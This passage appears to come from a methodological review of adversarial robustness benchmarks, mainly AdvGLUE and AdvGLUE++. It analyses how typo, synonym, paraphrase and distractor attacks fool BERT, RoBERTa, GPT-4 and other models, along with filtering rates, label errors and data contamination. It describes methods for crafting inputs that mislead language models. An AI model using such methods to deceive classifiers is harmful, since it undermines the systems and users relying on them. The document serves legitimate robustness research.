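Two further methods add a distraction to otherwise unchanged text. One appends randomly generated web links or user names. In a QNLI example, the question is "What was the population of the Dutch Republic before this emigration?" and the sentence breaks off just before giving the figure, so it does not contain the answer. With a random link after the question, all three surrogate models classified the sentence as containing the answer. The other appends statements such as "and true is true" to the second sentence of an inference pair. Wang and colleagues did not use distractions on QQP, where extra text in one question could change whether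 the two match.

The last four sources are existing collections that people wrote or generated from hand-made templates. AdvSQuAD is the most relevant to QNLI. It attacks reading-comprehension systems by adding a sentence that resembles an answer to the question but is about something else. AdvGLUE pairs the question directly with this distractor. For "What day was the Super Bowl played on?", the distractor is "The Champ Bowl was played on August 18th, 1991." It contains a date and most of the question's words but describes a different event. The correct label for every AdvSQuAD pair is that the sentence does not answer the question.

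CheckList supplies sentences that test negation and the order of events, such as "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying." StressTest supplies inference pairs that require arithmetic. ANLI contains inference pairs that people wrote to fool a model.

### What the filters removed

The word-level and paraphrase examples first had to pass the automatic filters described earlier by fooling all three surrogates (BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of RoBERTa models) and staying within the perturbation budget.

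Five crowdworkers labelled each remaining example. To qualify, a worker had to correctly label at least 85% of a practice batch of unaltered examples. An altered example stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of the five agreed on a label and that label matched the original.

The table shows each attack's success rate before and after this filtering. The rates are averages over the three surrogates, so none is for BERT alone.

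| Attack | SST-2, raw (%) | SST-2, curated (%) | QNLI, raw (%) | QNLI, curated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 95.38 | 8.97 | 67.03 | 2.87 |
| BERT-Attack | 39.77 | 4.04 | 60.53 | 2.69 |
| TextBugger | 88.08 | 8.85 | 82.54 | 5.87 |
| SememePSO | 89.08 | 8.29 | 71.88 | 3.92 |
| CompAttack | 31.91 | 4.02 | 67.24 | 4.09 |
| T3 | 97.69 | 10.45 | 96.41 | 7.59 |
| SCPN | 65.37 | 6.88 | 67.37 | 3.90 |
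| AdvFever | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

Wang and colleagues' own breakdown does not support their summary that around 90% of adversarial examples either change the meaning or mislead human readers. Most of the discarded examples never reached a human reader, as the next table shows for two of the attacks. Each column breaks down one attack's successes and adds up to 100%, apart from rounding.

| Outcome | TextFooler, SST-2 (%) | TextFooler, QNLI (%) | TextBugger, SST-2 (%) | TextBugger, QNLI (%) |
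|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not fool all three surrogates | 63.6 | 70.7 | 64.9 | 59.2 |
| Changed too many words | 11.1 | 13.0 | 22.4 | 25.3 |
| Fewer than four readers agreed | 10.6 | 9.8 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| Readers chose a different label | 5.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Kept | 9.4 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 7.1 |

An example that fools only one model can still be a valid adversarial example. Crowdworkers rejected 63% of the TextFooler examples they reviewed on SST-2 and 75% on QNLI, compared with 22% and 54% for TextBugger. This ranking agrees with the evidence in the last two sections that misspellings preserve the label better than word substitutions.

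The breakdown also gives a rough estimate of how often TextFooler succeeds with valid text against a single model. On SST-2, 36.4% of its successes fooled all three surrogates, and 9.4% passed every filter, so about 26% of the examples that fooled all three passed the later filters. If the other successes would have passed those filters equally often, a raw success rate of 95% falls to about 25%. The same calculation for QNLI gives about 9%. These figures are approximate, because examples that fool three models may differ in quality from those that fool one, but they are close to the rates that Hauser and colleagues found on other datasets with moderately strict similarity thresholds.

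Crowdworkers agreed least on QNLI. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. For QNLI, it was 0.68 on unaltered examples, 0.11 on altered examples before human filtering, and 0.44 on altered examples after filtering. For SST-2, the figures were 0.74, 0.26 and 0.52, respectively.

Wang and colleagues also report a human accuracy of 87% on the curated SST-2 examples and 85% on QNLI, but these figures largely result from how the examples were selected. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing one randomly chosen worker with the majority vote. They kept only examples on which at least four of the five workers agreed, so that worker would match the majority at least 80% of the time on average.

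Some labels in the benchmark are still wrong. In one published QQP example, the original questions were about learning mixed martial arts at the ages of 26 and 24. The attack changed the 26 to 24, which made the questions equivalent, but the benchmark still labels them "not equivalent" and so marks the correct answer as wrong.

### BERT's scores

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a new BERT-large for the test, using different random seeds than they used for the surrogate models. The table gives its accuracy on the GLUE development sets and on AdvGLUE. The majority-class scores come from the published label counts for the AdvGLUE test set.

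| Task | Clean accuracy (%) | AdvGLUE accuracy (%) | Random guessing (%) | Majority class in AdvGLUE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.23 | 33.03 | 50 | 58.5 |
| QNLI | 91.91 | 39.77 | 50 | 59.3 |
| RTE | 68.95 | 40.46 | 50 | 59.5 |
| MNLI, matched / mismatched | 85.78 / 85.57 | 28.72 / 27.05 | 33 | 37.9 |
| QQP | 90.72 | 37.91 | 50 | 70.4 |

The average score over the five tasks fell from 85.76 to 33.68. For QQP, this average uses the mean of accuracy and F1. F1 fell from 87.38 to 16.56, a larger drop than in accuracy.

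The next table shows BERT-large's accuracy by type of attack. Each figure is an average over the tasks that include the attack, so the score from random guessing depends on MNLI's share of the average, since MNLI has three labels.

| Type of attack | Test examples | BERT-large (%) | Random guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos (TextBugger) | 933 | 31.96 | 47 |
| Similar word vectors (TextFooler) | 431 | 42.02 | 47 |
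| Words that fit the context (BERT-Attack) | 324 | 45.18 | 47 |
| Substitutes from a database (SememePSO) | 496 | 45.86 | 47 |
| Combined word-level edits (CompAttack) | 362 | 33.85 | 47 |
| Syntactic paraphrase | 672 | 44.86 | 47 |
| Added distractions | 1,013 | 24.16 | 46 |
| CheckList templates | 303 | 16.33 | 50 |
| StressTest arithmetic | 194 | 23.20 | 33 |
| ANLI | 193 | 13.47 | 33 |
| AdvSQuAD distractors | 57 | 10.53 | 50 |

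Typos hurt BERT's performance more than any of the three pure substitution methods, which is consistent with its weakness for misspellings. BERT scored lowest on the AdvSQuAD distractors, where it got only 6 of the 57 pairs right. These errors are systematic, since a classifier that always answered "no answer here" would have got all 57 right. BERT evidently treats a sentence as an answer when it shares words with the question and contains the right kind of detail.

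### Whether BERT is worse than chance

Wang and colleagues point out that BERT scores below random guessing on every task. However, much of the test set consists of examples selected because an earlier fine-tuned BERT had misclassified them, and no examples were selected for errors made by random guessing. The scores therefore do not mean that random guessing would classify altered text better than BERT in general.

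A simplified case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 1,000 altered texts. On 900 of them, any newly fine-tuned model has a 10% chance of error, and on the other 100 it has an 80% chance. If the errors are otherwise independent, a new model's accuracy on all the texts is

(900 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 83%.

Now keep only the texts that three earlier models all got wrong. On average, that leaves 900 × 0.1³ = 0.9 of the easier texts and 100 × 0.8³ = 51.2 of the harder ones. A fourth model's accuracy on these is

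(0.9 × 0.9 + 51.2 × 0.2) / 52.1 = 21%.

The same model is thus right on 83% of altered text in general and 21% of the filtered set. BERT's 33.03% on SST-2 shows that many errors recur after fine-tuning again with a different seed, which an attacker with a surrogate model could exploit.

BERT scored lowest on the examples that were not filtered, which complicates this explanation. Wang and colleagues did not filter the distractions and the human-written examples, which make up 1,760 of the 4,978 test examples, because they considered them valid by design or already checked.

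Some of these examples were probably still selected because they fooled a model. When Neerudu and colleagues added irrelevant words to SST-2 and QNLI text, BERT-base kept 99% of its accuracy. Random links and empty statements are therefore unlikely to reduce accuracy to 24% unless the benchmark mainly includes cases where they had already caused errors, though Wang and colleagues describe no such selection step. ANLI's writers were deliberately trying to fool a model. The CheckList and AdvSQuAD results look more like real gaps in what BERT has learned, since template sentences and distractors test specific skills.

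Wang and colleagues discuss a related objection, that a model could do well on AdvGLUE simply by making different errors from the surrogates. They reply that ELECTRA, an encoder pretrained with a different method and not used in the filtering, averages 41.69, while RoBERTa, which was used in the filtering, averages 50.21. If the benchmark only measured resemblance to the surrogates, RoBERTa should have scored lower than ELECTRA. The scores by task make this reply less convincing.

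| Task | RoBERTa-large (%) | ELECTRA-large (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 58.52 | 58.59 |
| QNLI | 52.48 | 57.54 |
| QQP, accuracy / F1 | 57.11 / 41.80 | 61.37 / 42.40 |
| MNLI, matched / mismatched | 50.78 / 39.62 | 14.62 / 20.22 |
| RTE | 45.39 | 23.03 |

ELECTRA scores lower than RoBERTa only on MNLI and RTE. The two are practically equal on SST-2, and ELECTRA is ahead on QNLI and QQP. Averaged over these last three tasks, ELECTRA scores 56.0 and RoBERTa 53.5, so the order reverses.

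ELECTRA's two low scores are also strange. It reached about 90% on both tasks with clean text, and the adversarial examples were not selected based on its errors, yet it did far worse than guessing on them. If the two RTE labels had been swapped by mistake, 23.03% would correspond to a true accuracy of 76.97%, close to the 78.95% of DeBERTa, another encoder in the comparison. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, but two such unusual scores are weak support for a general claim.

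The QNLI scores fit the objection. BERT and RoBERTa, the two surrogate families, score lowest of the six ordinary fine-tuned models. The other four (ELECTRA, DeBERTa, T5 and ALBERT) score between 57.54% and 63.84%. These four are also newer, so selection may not explain the whole gap. The reply is right that the examples transfer, because all four lost more than 30 points on QNLI.

Comparing two versions of BERT avoids much of the problem. BERT-large averaged 33.68 with ordinary fine-tuning and 30.29 with SMART, a fine-tuning method that discourages large changes in output when the input changes slightly. SMART lowered accuracy on all five tasks, including from 33.03% to 25.21% on SST-2 and from 39.77% to 34.61% on QNLI. The surrogates had ordinary fine-tuning, so the selection should, if anything, have favoured the SMART model. Only one score is reported per method, so some of the difference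 could be due to the random seed. SMART raised RoBERTa's average from 50.21 to 53.71, so the result for BERT does not apply to every encoder.

### Later models

DeBERTa had the highest average in the original comparison, at 60.86. More recent changes to BERT itself have brought smaller gains. *IM-BERT* (2025), which modifies BERT using the implicit Euler method, a technique for solving differential equations, reports an average accuracy up to 9.33 points higher than SMART's on BERT-large. If the baseline is the 30.29 above, its average would be about 40.

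Large language models do much better than fine-tuned encoders, even without fine-tuning on the tasks. *DecodingTrust* (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a short description of each task and asked for a label. The next table compares them with two fine-tuned encoders and the best model on the AdvGLUE leaderboard at the time. The last column is the plain average of six accuracies, counting the two MNLI sets separately, so the encoders' averages differ slightly from those above.

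| Model | SST-2 (%) | QNLI (%) | QQP (%) | RTE (%) | MNLI, matched / mismatched (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 33.0 | 39.8 | 37.9 | 40.5 | 28.7 / 27.1 | 34.5 |
| DeBERTa-large | 57.9 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 79.0 | 58.4 / 52.5 | 61.0 |
| Best on leaderboard | 59.1 | 64.0 | 69.7 | 79.9 | 64.0 / 57.9 | 65.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 67.0 | 82.0 | 81.9 | 57.7 / 53.0 | 67.4 |
| GPT-4 | 69.9 | 80.2 | 92.2 | 88.8 | 70.0 / 68.0 | 78.2 |

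On the matching unaltered examples, GPT-4 averaged 87.6% and the best leaderboard model, an encoder, averaged 92.7%. The adversarial changes lowered GPT-4's average by only about 9 points, compared with 27 for the encoder. Warning GPT-4 in the prompt that an adversary might have altered the text made almost no difference, and it averaged 78.4%.

The AdvSQuAD distractors, which fooled BERT-large in 51 of 57 cases, never fooled GPT-4 and fooled GPT-3.5 about 11% of the time. GPT-4 got 32% of the examples from automatic sentence-level attacks wrong, compared with 20% of the word-level ones. Changing a single word could still flip its sentiment prediction, as when "experienced" was replaced with "skilled" in one review.

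GPT-4's advantage on AdvGLUE may come from understanding altered text better, or just from making different errors from BERT and RoBERTa. *DecodingTrust* introduced AdvGLUE++ to test GPT-4 on examples built for models more like it. It applies five word-level attacks to examples from the same tasks, but with the open language models Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna as surrogates. These models have no classification layer, so the attacks use the probability the surrogate gives each possible answer.

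| Test set | GPT-3.5: SST-2 (%) | GPT-3.5: QNLI (%) | GPT-3.5: average (%) | GPT-4: SST-2 (%) | GPT-4: QNLI (%) | GPT-4: average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE | 62.6 | 67.0 | 67.4 | 69.9 | 80.2 | 78.2 |
| AdvGLUE++, Alpaca | 64.9 | 54.2 | 49.2 | 77.2 | 57.5 | 55.6 |
| AdvGLUE++, Vicuna | 72.9 | 71.1 | 50.4 | 84.6 | 76.4 | 59.0 |
| AdvGLUE++, StableVicuna | 70.6 | 59.6 | 59.7 | 78.6 | 65.4 | 63.3 |

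GPT-4's average dropped by 15 to 23 points from AdvGLUE to AdvGLUE++, so part of its lead on AdvGLUE came from the choice of surrogates. The change varied by task: both models scored higher on SST-2, but GPT-4's accuracy on QQP fell from 92.2% to 23.1% on the examples built against Alpaca.

AdvGLUE++ has no sentence-level or human-written examples, so a closer comparison uses only word-level attacks. GPT-4 got 20% of these wrong on AdvGLUE and 35% to 47% on AdvGLUE++, depending on the surrogate model. However, the main account of how AdvGLUE++ was built does not mention human filtering like AdvGLUE's, so some of the extra errors may be correct answers to text whose meaning the attack had changed. This is a particular risk on QQP.

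More recent work still uses AdvGLUE++, though not on the newest models. In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) tested LLaMA-2, an open model family from 2023, on three of the tasks. The table shows how many points of accuracy each version lost on adversarial text compared with clean text. The "chat" versions had extra training to follow instructions.

| Model | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI |
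|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, base | 0.14 | 9.90 | 4.70 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, chat | 22.11 | 34.46 | 17.66 |
| LLaMA-2 13B, base | 18.78 | 37.51 | 6.80 |
| LLaMA-2 13B, chat | 41.55 | 32.63 | 31.40 |

Asante and colleagues conclude that the chat models are generally more vulnerable because they follow instructions more closely, and that larger models are not necessarily more robust. But they report the drops in accuracy without the clean accuracies, which raises the same problem as the robustness ratio. The 7B base model's drop of 0.14 points on SST-2 could mean that it was close to guessing on both the clean and the adversarial examples. The same doubt applies to their finding that compressing a model tends to make it more robust.

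They also tested Qwen-2.5, a more recent model family, and found similar trends. None of these papers gives an AdvGLUE score for a model released in 2026, so the GPT-4 results are dated and probably understate what current models can do.

### Public examples in training data

Scores for later models may also be too high if those models were trained on the test's examples. AdvGLUE's development examples and their labels have been on a public website since 2021, so any model trained on a broad collection of web text since then could have learned from them. BERT could not have, because its pretraining ended in 2018.

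The test set is safer from memorisation but not completely protected, because its automatically generated examples are altered versions of GLUE development sentences, which have been public with their labels since 2018. A model that had memorised "a good film" as positive might match a misspelled copy to the original and output the memorised label. The ANLI and AdvSQuAD examples also come from collections that predate AdvGLUE.

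Evaluators without access to the hidden test labels have to rely on the public examples. *aiXamine* (2025), a system for testing the safety of language models, includes 576 AdvGLUE prompts, which most likely come from the 738 public examples. *Generalizing Trust* (2025) fine-tuned small language models on one part of AdvGLUE++ to make them more robust and tested them on another. The experiment is legitimate, but the resulting models cannot be compared on AdvGLUE++ with models that were not trained on it.

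None of this proves that a particular commercial model trained on AdvGLUE. Outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data, so the practical alternative is to write new test examples. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), which runs contamination checks on the GLUE development sets, also builds new inference pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. It excludes any sentence that shares a run of 13 tokens with the training data of OLMo, an open language model. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answers, and only the 368 pairs whose labels all agreed were kept. That is fewer pairs than in MRPC's development set, so small differences between models would be hard to tell from chance.

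## What task size and domain explain

AdvGLUE contains no MRPC examples, so its scores can't show whether the smallest of the four main tasks is also the easiest to attack. It might be, because SST-2 has about 18 times as many training examples as MRPC and QNLI has 29 times as many, and more examples might teach BERT to depend less on individual words. But the domains also differ, since MRPC consists of news, SST-2 of film reviews and QNLI of Wikipedia text. A difference in vulnerability among these three tasks could therefore come from size, domain or something else, such as text length.

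### Learners' errors as an attack

The most useful comparison comes from *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors* (2020), in which Yin, Long and colleagues ran the same attack against BERT-base on all three tasks. They altered the development sets with the kinds of mistakes that learners of English make, drawing on NUCLE, a corpus of about 59,800 sentences from student essays, each paired with a correction. The eight kinds of error involved articles, prepositions, linking words, noun number, subject-verb agreement, verb form, word choice and word order.

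Most kinds of error have a confusion set, a list of words that the attack may exchange for one another. For articles, the set is "a", "an", "the" and no article, and for a noun, it is the singular and the plural. The set for word choice contains ten WordNet synonyms of the original word, so this part of the attack is closer to ordinary word substitution than to learners' actual mistakes. Word-choice substitutions also did the most damage, making up about half of the edits in successful greedy attacks on MRPC and SST-2.

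Yin and colleagues first inserted errors at random, matching how often each kind occurs in the essays. They then searched for the most harmful errors. Their greedy search ranks words as TextFooler does and tries every permitted error on each word in turn. Their genetic search works with 60 altered versions of the sentence at a time. The attacks could change up to 15% of the words, a generous limit given that the learners got about 6% wrong. On MRPC they could edit only the first sentence of a pair, and on QNLI only the sentence that may contain the answer.

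The table gives results for BERT-base. The after-attack accuracies are calculated from the success rates. The margins are 95% sampling margins, based on the examples BERT classified correctly before the attack (about 353 for MRPC, 803 for SST-2 and 4,948 for QNLI).

| | MRPC | SST-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 86.48 | 92.08 | 90.58 |
| Success of random errors (%) | 3.69 | 4.73 | 2.33 |
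| Success of greedy search (%) | 31.25 ± 4.8 | 33.54 ± 3.3 | 25.43 ± 1.2 |
| Accuracy after greedy search (%) | 59.5 | 61.2 | 67.5 |
| Success of genetic search (%) | 59.01 ± 5.1 | 58.53 ± 3.4 | – |
| Accuracy after genetic search (%) | 35.4 | 38.2 | – |
| Majority-class score (%) | 68 | 51 | 50 |

Random errors did little harm, even though they changed 13% to 15% of the words, compared with about 8% for the greedy search. The genetic search succeeded nearly twice as often as the greedy search, a much larger gain than Morris and colleagues found for synonym attacks. Yin and colleagues did not run the genetic search on QNLI because the search is slow and the development set is large, so we don't know whether QNLI's advantage would hold against a stronger search.

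MRPC and SST-2 differ by 2.3 points under greedy search, which is within the 5.8-point margin on that difference, and by half a point under genetic search. QNLI's lower rate is harder to attribute to chance. It is 8.1 points below SST-2, with a margin of 3.5, and 5.8 points below MRPC, just over the margin of 5.0. These margins account for the choice of development examples but not for variation between fine-tuning runs.

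After-attack accuracy is also similar on SST-2 (61%) and MRPC (59.5%), but a constant answer would score much higher on MRPC. Under attack, the SST-2 classifier is still ten points more accurate than a constant answer, while the MRPC classifier is more than eight points less accurate than a program that always answers "equivalent", even though the attack success rate is no higher on MRPC than on SST-2.

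The success rate that Yin and colleagues report for MRPC implies that BERT's accuracy on the altered development set is 59.5%, but in their later experiment with greedy search it starts from 46%, and they do not explain the difference. If 46% were correct, the success rate would be about 47% and MRPC would clearly be the most vulnerable of the three tasks.

The evidence that these edits preserve the label is also uneven across tasks. Two of the researchers labelled 100 altered SST-2 sentences and 100 altered MNLI pairs and gave the same answer as for the original text in about 88% of cases. They did not check MRPC or QNLI.

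### The order changes with the model

Yin and colleagues ran the same attack on three other encoders. InferSent, their baseline, is an older sentence encoder. ELMo is a pretrained recurrent network, which they left unchanged while training a new classification network on top. The table gives the greedy attack's success rates in percent.

| Encoder | MRPC | SST-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 53.42 | 43.44 | 44.92 |
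| ELMo | 60.84 | 37.55 | 39.12 |
| BERT | 31.25 | 33.54 | 25.43 |
| RoBERTa | 20.45 | 31.06 | 19.82 |

MRPC is the most vulnerable task for InferSent and, by far, for ELMo. For RoBERTa, MRPC is about as robust as QNLI, and SST-2 is the most vulnerable. The datasets and permitted edits are the same for every model, so neither training set size nor domain alone can determine how the tasks rank.

A small training set may matter more when the model has more to learn from it. The network on top of ELMo starts from random weights and has to learn to compare sentences using only MRPC's 3,668 training pairs, while BERT and RoBERTa start with nearly all of their weights pretrained. RoBERTa was pretrained on about ten times as much text as BERT, and its advantage over BERT is 11 points on MRPC but less than 3 on SST-2. This explanation fits the table, but the table can't confirm it because the encoders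 differ in many other ways.

Each rate above covers only the examples that the model classified correctly, and a more accurate model gets more of the difficult ones right. Yin and colleagues therefore also compared the models on the examples that all of them classified correctly. This lowered the greedy attack's success rate against BERT from 31.25% to 22.1% on MRPC, but only from 33.54% to 30.0% on SST-2. They do not report the number of shared examples. For MRPC it can be at most 308, the number that InferSent got right, and with 200 to 308 pairs the 7.9-point gap between the two tasks would have a margin of error of six to seven points.

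SST-2 is probably the more vulnerable task on these easier examples. Many of the MRPC pairs that the attack succeeded on seem to have been difficult pairs that at least one other model had already misclassified. Dividing by the number of correct predictions adjusts a success rate for clean accuracy, but a task with many borderline examples will still look vulnerable.

### The order changes with the attack

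Two further studies report synonym and spelling attacks on BERT-base for several of these tasks. In *Flooding-X*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) developed a defence and measured how often three attacks succeeded against ordinary fine-tuned BERT. The success rates below (%) are for the full MRPC and SST-2 test sets and for 800 random examples each from QNLI and IMDB.

| Attack | MRPC | SST-2 | QNLI | IMDB |
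|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 92.8 | 88.4 | 94.2 | 74.2 |
| BERT-Attack | 91.5 | 90.6 | 96.1 | 76.1 |
| TextBugger | 86.2 | 55.8 | 88.0 | 47.7 |

QNLI is the least vulnerable GLUE task under the grammatical attack, but here it is the most vulnerable under all three attacks. SST-2 goes from the highest attack success rate to the lowest of the three GLUE tasks. With TextFooler, the 5.8-point gap between QNLI and SST-2 is well above the margin of error of about 2.3 points, while the gap between QNLI and MRPC is within sampling error. QNLI was also the most vulnerable when Jones and colleagues applied misspellings to every word. The success rates, calculated from their accuracies, were 99% on QNLI, 91% on SST-2 and 89% on MRPC.

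Invalid attacks may explain part of the reversal. When Wang and colleagues built AdvGLUE, crowdworkers accepted 37% of the TextFooler examples they reviewed on SST-2 and 25% of those on QNLI. If the same shares of the successes in the table were valid, TextFooler's success rates would drop to about 33% on SST-2 and 24% on QNLI, and SST-2 would again be the more vulnerable task. The adjustment is rough because the reviewed examples had already passed the benchmark's automatic filters. None of these studies reports a similar acceptance rate for MRPC.

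In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) used TextFooler and the character-level attack DeepWordBug on MRPC, QNLI and IMDB. The attack success rates they report do not match their accuracies. On MRPC, TextFooler lowered accuracy from 82.38% to 9.80%, so it broke about 88% of the correct predictions, but the paper reports a success rate of 71.83%. The table compares the reported rates with those calculated from the accuracies.

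| Attack and task | Clean accuracy (%) | After-attack accuracy (%) | Reported success (%) | Success implied by the accuracies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, MRPC | 82.38 | 9.80 | 71.83 | 88.1 |
| TextFooler, QNLI | 89.88 | 8.91 | 87.35 | 90.1 |
| TextFooler, IMDB | 94.84 | 10.18 | 88.46 | 89.3 |
| DeepWordBug, MRPC | 82.38 | 7.78 | 72.00 | 90.6 |
| DeepWordBug, QNLI | 89.88 | 8.21 | 77.54 | 90.9 |
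| DeepWordBug, IMDB | 95.40 | 9.54 | 59.41 | 90.0 |

The reported attack success rates put MRPC 15 points below QNLI in vulnerability to TextFooler. When the rates are calculated from the accuracies, the two tasks are only two points apart, which is at the edge of sampling error, and all six tasks fall between 88% and 91%. The attack breaks about nine in ten predictions on every task, which leaves little room for differences between tasks to show.

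Lippmann and colleagues also counted the errors that the model made with at least 65% confidence. After TextFooler, there were 952 on MRPC (55% of the test examples) and 1,923 on QNLI (35%). TextFooler stops once a prediction flips, so if each edit moved the probabilities only slightly, the model's confidence in most errors would be close to 50%. The higher share on MRPC suggests that a single edit moves the probabilities further there, but it may just mean that BERT is overconfident after ten passes over MRPC's small training set.

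### Other differences between the tasks

The effect of text length depends on how an attack limits its edits. Under a cap of 15% of words, an attack can change two words in an average sentence on SST-2, three on MRPC and four on QNLI, so Yin and colleagues' attack could change the most words on QNLI, where it succeeded least. With a fixed number of edits, long texts are harder to attack because each edit affects a smaller share of the words. Pruthi and colleagues found that one misspelling overturned 49% of BERT's correct predictions on SST, where a sentence has about 19 words, and 33% on MRPC, where a pair has about 44. If the attack may misspell every word, as in the work of Jones and colleagues, long texts give it more chances to succeed.

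SST-2 examples contain only one text, but MNLI and QNLI examples contain two, so researchers have to choose which text the attack may edit. In the MNLI results of Li and colleagues, TextFooler turned about 89% of BERT's correct predictions into errors by editing the second sentence and about 70% by editing the first, with the model and task unchanged. This 18-point gap is more than twice as large as any gap between the three GLUE tasks under the grammatical attack. Yin and colleagues did not let their attacks edit the QNLI question, which is much shorter than the sentence paired with it. Liu and colleagues do not state any such restriction. If their attacks could also change the question, that might explain why robustness on QNLI looks so much lower in their results.

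**Label balance.** Suppose an attack breaks 40% of the correct "equivalent" predictions and 10% of the correct "not equivalent" ones, and that the model is equally accurate on both labels. On a balanced dataset, the overall success rate is 25%. With MRPC's 68% of paraphrases, it is

0.68 × 40% + 0.32 × 10% = 30.4%.

Label balance alone can thus produce a five-point gap, about as large as the gap between QNLI and MRPC under greedy search. Reporting a separate success rate for each label would remove this effect, but none of the three studies reports one.

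Nearly any substitution in one MRPC sentence makes the pair look less alike, which helps an attack on a paraphrase. To attack a pair that is not a paraphrase, an edit would have to make the sentences look more alike, which is harder with a short list of errors. In one successful attack by Yin and colleagues, "in the week that ended June 15, compared with" became "in the workweek that ended Junes 15, liken with". The other sentence still had "week" and "compared".

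QNLI depends on shared words too. For the question "What are the most active parts of ctenophora?", the answer sentence originally referred to "the most active parts of the animal". Changing "active" to "alive" fooled one of the encoders. The edit removed a word the sentence shared with the question, but it also made the sentence a less exact answer, so a reader could reasonably dispute the label.

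SST-2 has no second text to match, which may explain why TextBugger succeeded only 55.8% of the time there and more than 86% of the time on the two pair tasks. But the single misspellings in Pruthi and colleagues' attack did more harm on SST than on MRPC, so word overlap between texts cannot be the whole explanation. A direct test would compare attack success rates on MRPC pairs with the same label and length but different numbers of shared words.

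### Changing the amount of training data

Training one model on different amounts of data from the same task can isolate the effect of training size, which comparing tasks can't do. Nookala, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) did this in *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding*, with very small training sets and ALBERT, an encoder related to BERT. They used LM-BFF, a method that turns classification into filling in a missing word. For SST-2, it adds "It was" and a blank after the review, and the model learns to prefer "great" or "terrible" in the blank. The input also includes a labelled example of each class.

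The table shows accuracy on ordinary GLUE text and on AdvGLUE, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets. The share lost is the drop in accuracy from GLUE to AdvGLUE, as a percentage of GLUE accuracy.

| Training examples per label | SST-2: clean (%) | SST-2: AdvGLUE (%) | SST-2: share lost (%) | MNLI: clean (%) | MNLI: AdvGLUE (%) | MNLI: share lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 92.6 | 56.5 (5.0) | 39 | 69.1 | 49.1 (4.8) | 29 |
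| 32 | 93.2 | 55.3 (3.0) | 41 | 75.2 | 49.9 (3.2) | 34 |
| 64 | 94.0 | 54.1 (0.9) | 42 | 76.7 | 47.1 (1.5) | 39 |
| 128 | 94.2 | 58.8 (2.3) | 38 | 80.8 | 51.7 (3.4) | 36 |
| 256 | 94.7 | 63.1 (2.9) | 33 | 83.2 | 53.6 (1.5) | 36 |

Accuracy on AdvGLUE rose by 6.6 points on SST-2 and 4.5 on MNLI between the smallest and the largest training set, with most of the gain coming above 64 examples per label. The relative loss fell with more examples on SST-2 but not on MNLI, where it was 29% with 16 examples and 36% with 256, although Nookala and colleagues conclude that more examples reduce it on both tasks. The weakest MNLI model had less accuracy to lose, a problem that also affects the robustness ratio.

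They also fine-tuned ALBERT in the ordinary way, once on the full training sets and once on 64 examples per label. On SST-2, training on the full set raised clean accuracy from 85.6% to 95.2% and AdvGLUE accuracy from 56.2% to 66.8%. On QNLI, clean accuracy rose by 18.5 points, from 76.8% to 95.3%, but AdvGLUE accuracy rose by only 4.2 points, from 59.6% to 63.8%, which is less than the standard deviation of the small-sample runs. On QQP, AdvGLUE accuracy did not rise. The extra data made the model better at the task, but how much it helped on altered text varied by task.

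The only evidence for BERT itself comes from comparing two studies. BERT-large, trained with LM-BFF on 64 examples per label, scored 89.8% on clean SST-2 text and 29.9% on AdvGLUE. Wang and colleagues' BERT-large, fine-tuned on a training set more than 500 times as large, scored 93.2% and 33.0%. The training methods differ, and AdvGLUE puts the fully trained model at a disadvantage because the benchmark's examples had to fool a similar BERT. Even so, the large training set evidently did not protect BERT against these examples.

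All of these AdvGLUE tests use fixed examples. An attack that searches for each trained model's weaknesses might give a different result. Lippmann and colleagues used such an attack, TextFooler, but on a recurrent network with no pretraining. They trained one version on all 25,000 IMDB reviews and another on a random 2,500. Clean accuracy was 88.03% with the full set and 78.55% with the smaller one. They report that the attack flipped 82.22% and 78.56% of labels, respectively, and they take a lower percentage as a sign of greater robustness.

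The second percentage, however, is almost identical to the clean accuracy. That would happen if the percentages were shares of all reviews and the attack had broken every correct prediction of the model trained on a tenth of the data. On this reading, the attack success rate was 93% with the full training set and 100% with the smaller one, so less data made the network slightly more vulnerable.

The number of training steps complicates any such experiment. With Yin and colleagues' settings of three passes in batches of 16, BERT receives about 690 weight updates on MRPC and 19,600 on QNLI. Mosbach and colleagues found that runs on small datasets failed more because of too few updates than because of too few examples, and the same could be true of weak robustness. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) suggests that dataset size also affects attempts to improve robustness.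 Adding automatically reworded copies of the training texts could make models harder to attack, but on smaller datasets such as MR it could also make them easier to attack.

### Changing the domain

MNLI's mismatched set comes from kinds of text absent from the training data, so comparing it with the matched set changes the domain but keeps the task and the trained model the same. Yin and colleagues' greedy search turned 28.76% of BERT's correct predictions into errors on the matched set and 32.04% on the mismatched set. Each set has roughly 9,800 pairs, which gives the 3.3-point difference a margin of error of 1.4 points. The rate was higher on the mismatched set for all four encoders, although RoBERTa's gap was under one point.

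This is the clearest sign of a domain effect in these studies, but the effect is small. BERT's clean accuracy was a point higher on the mismatched set, so a harder task does not explain the extra vulnerability. The two sets may still differ in sentence length or in how many words the attack can change.

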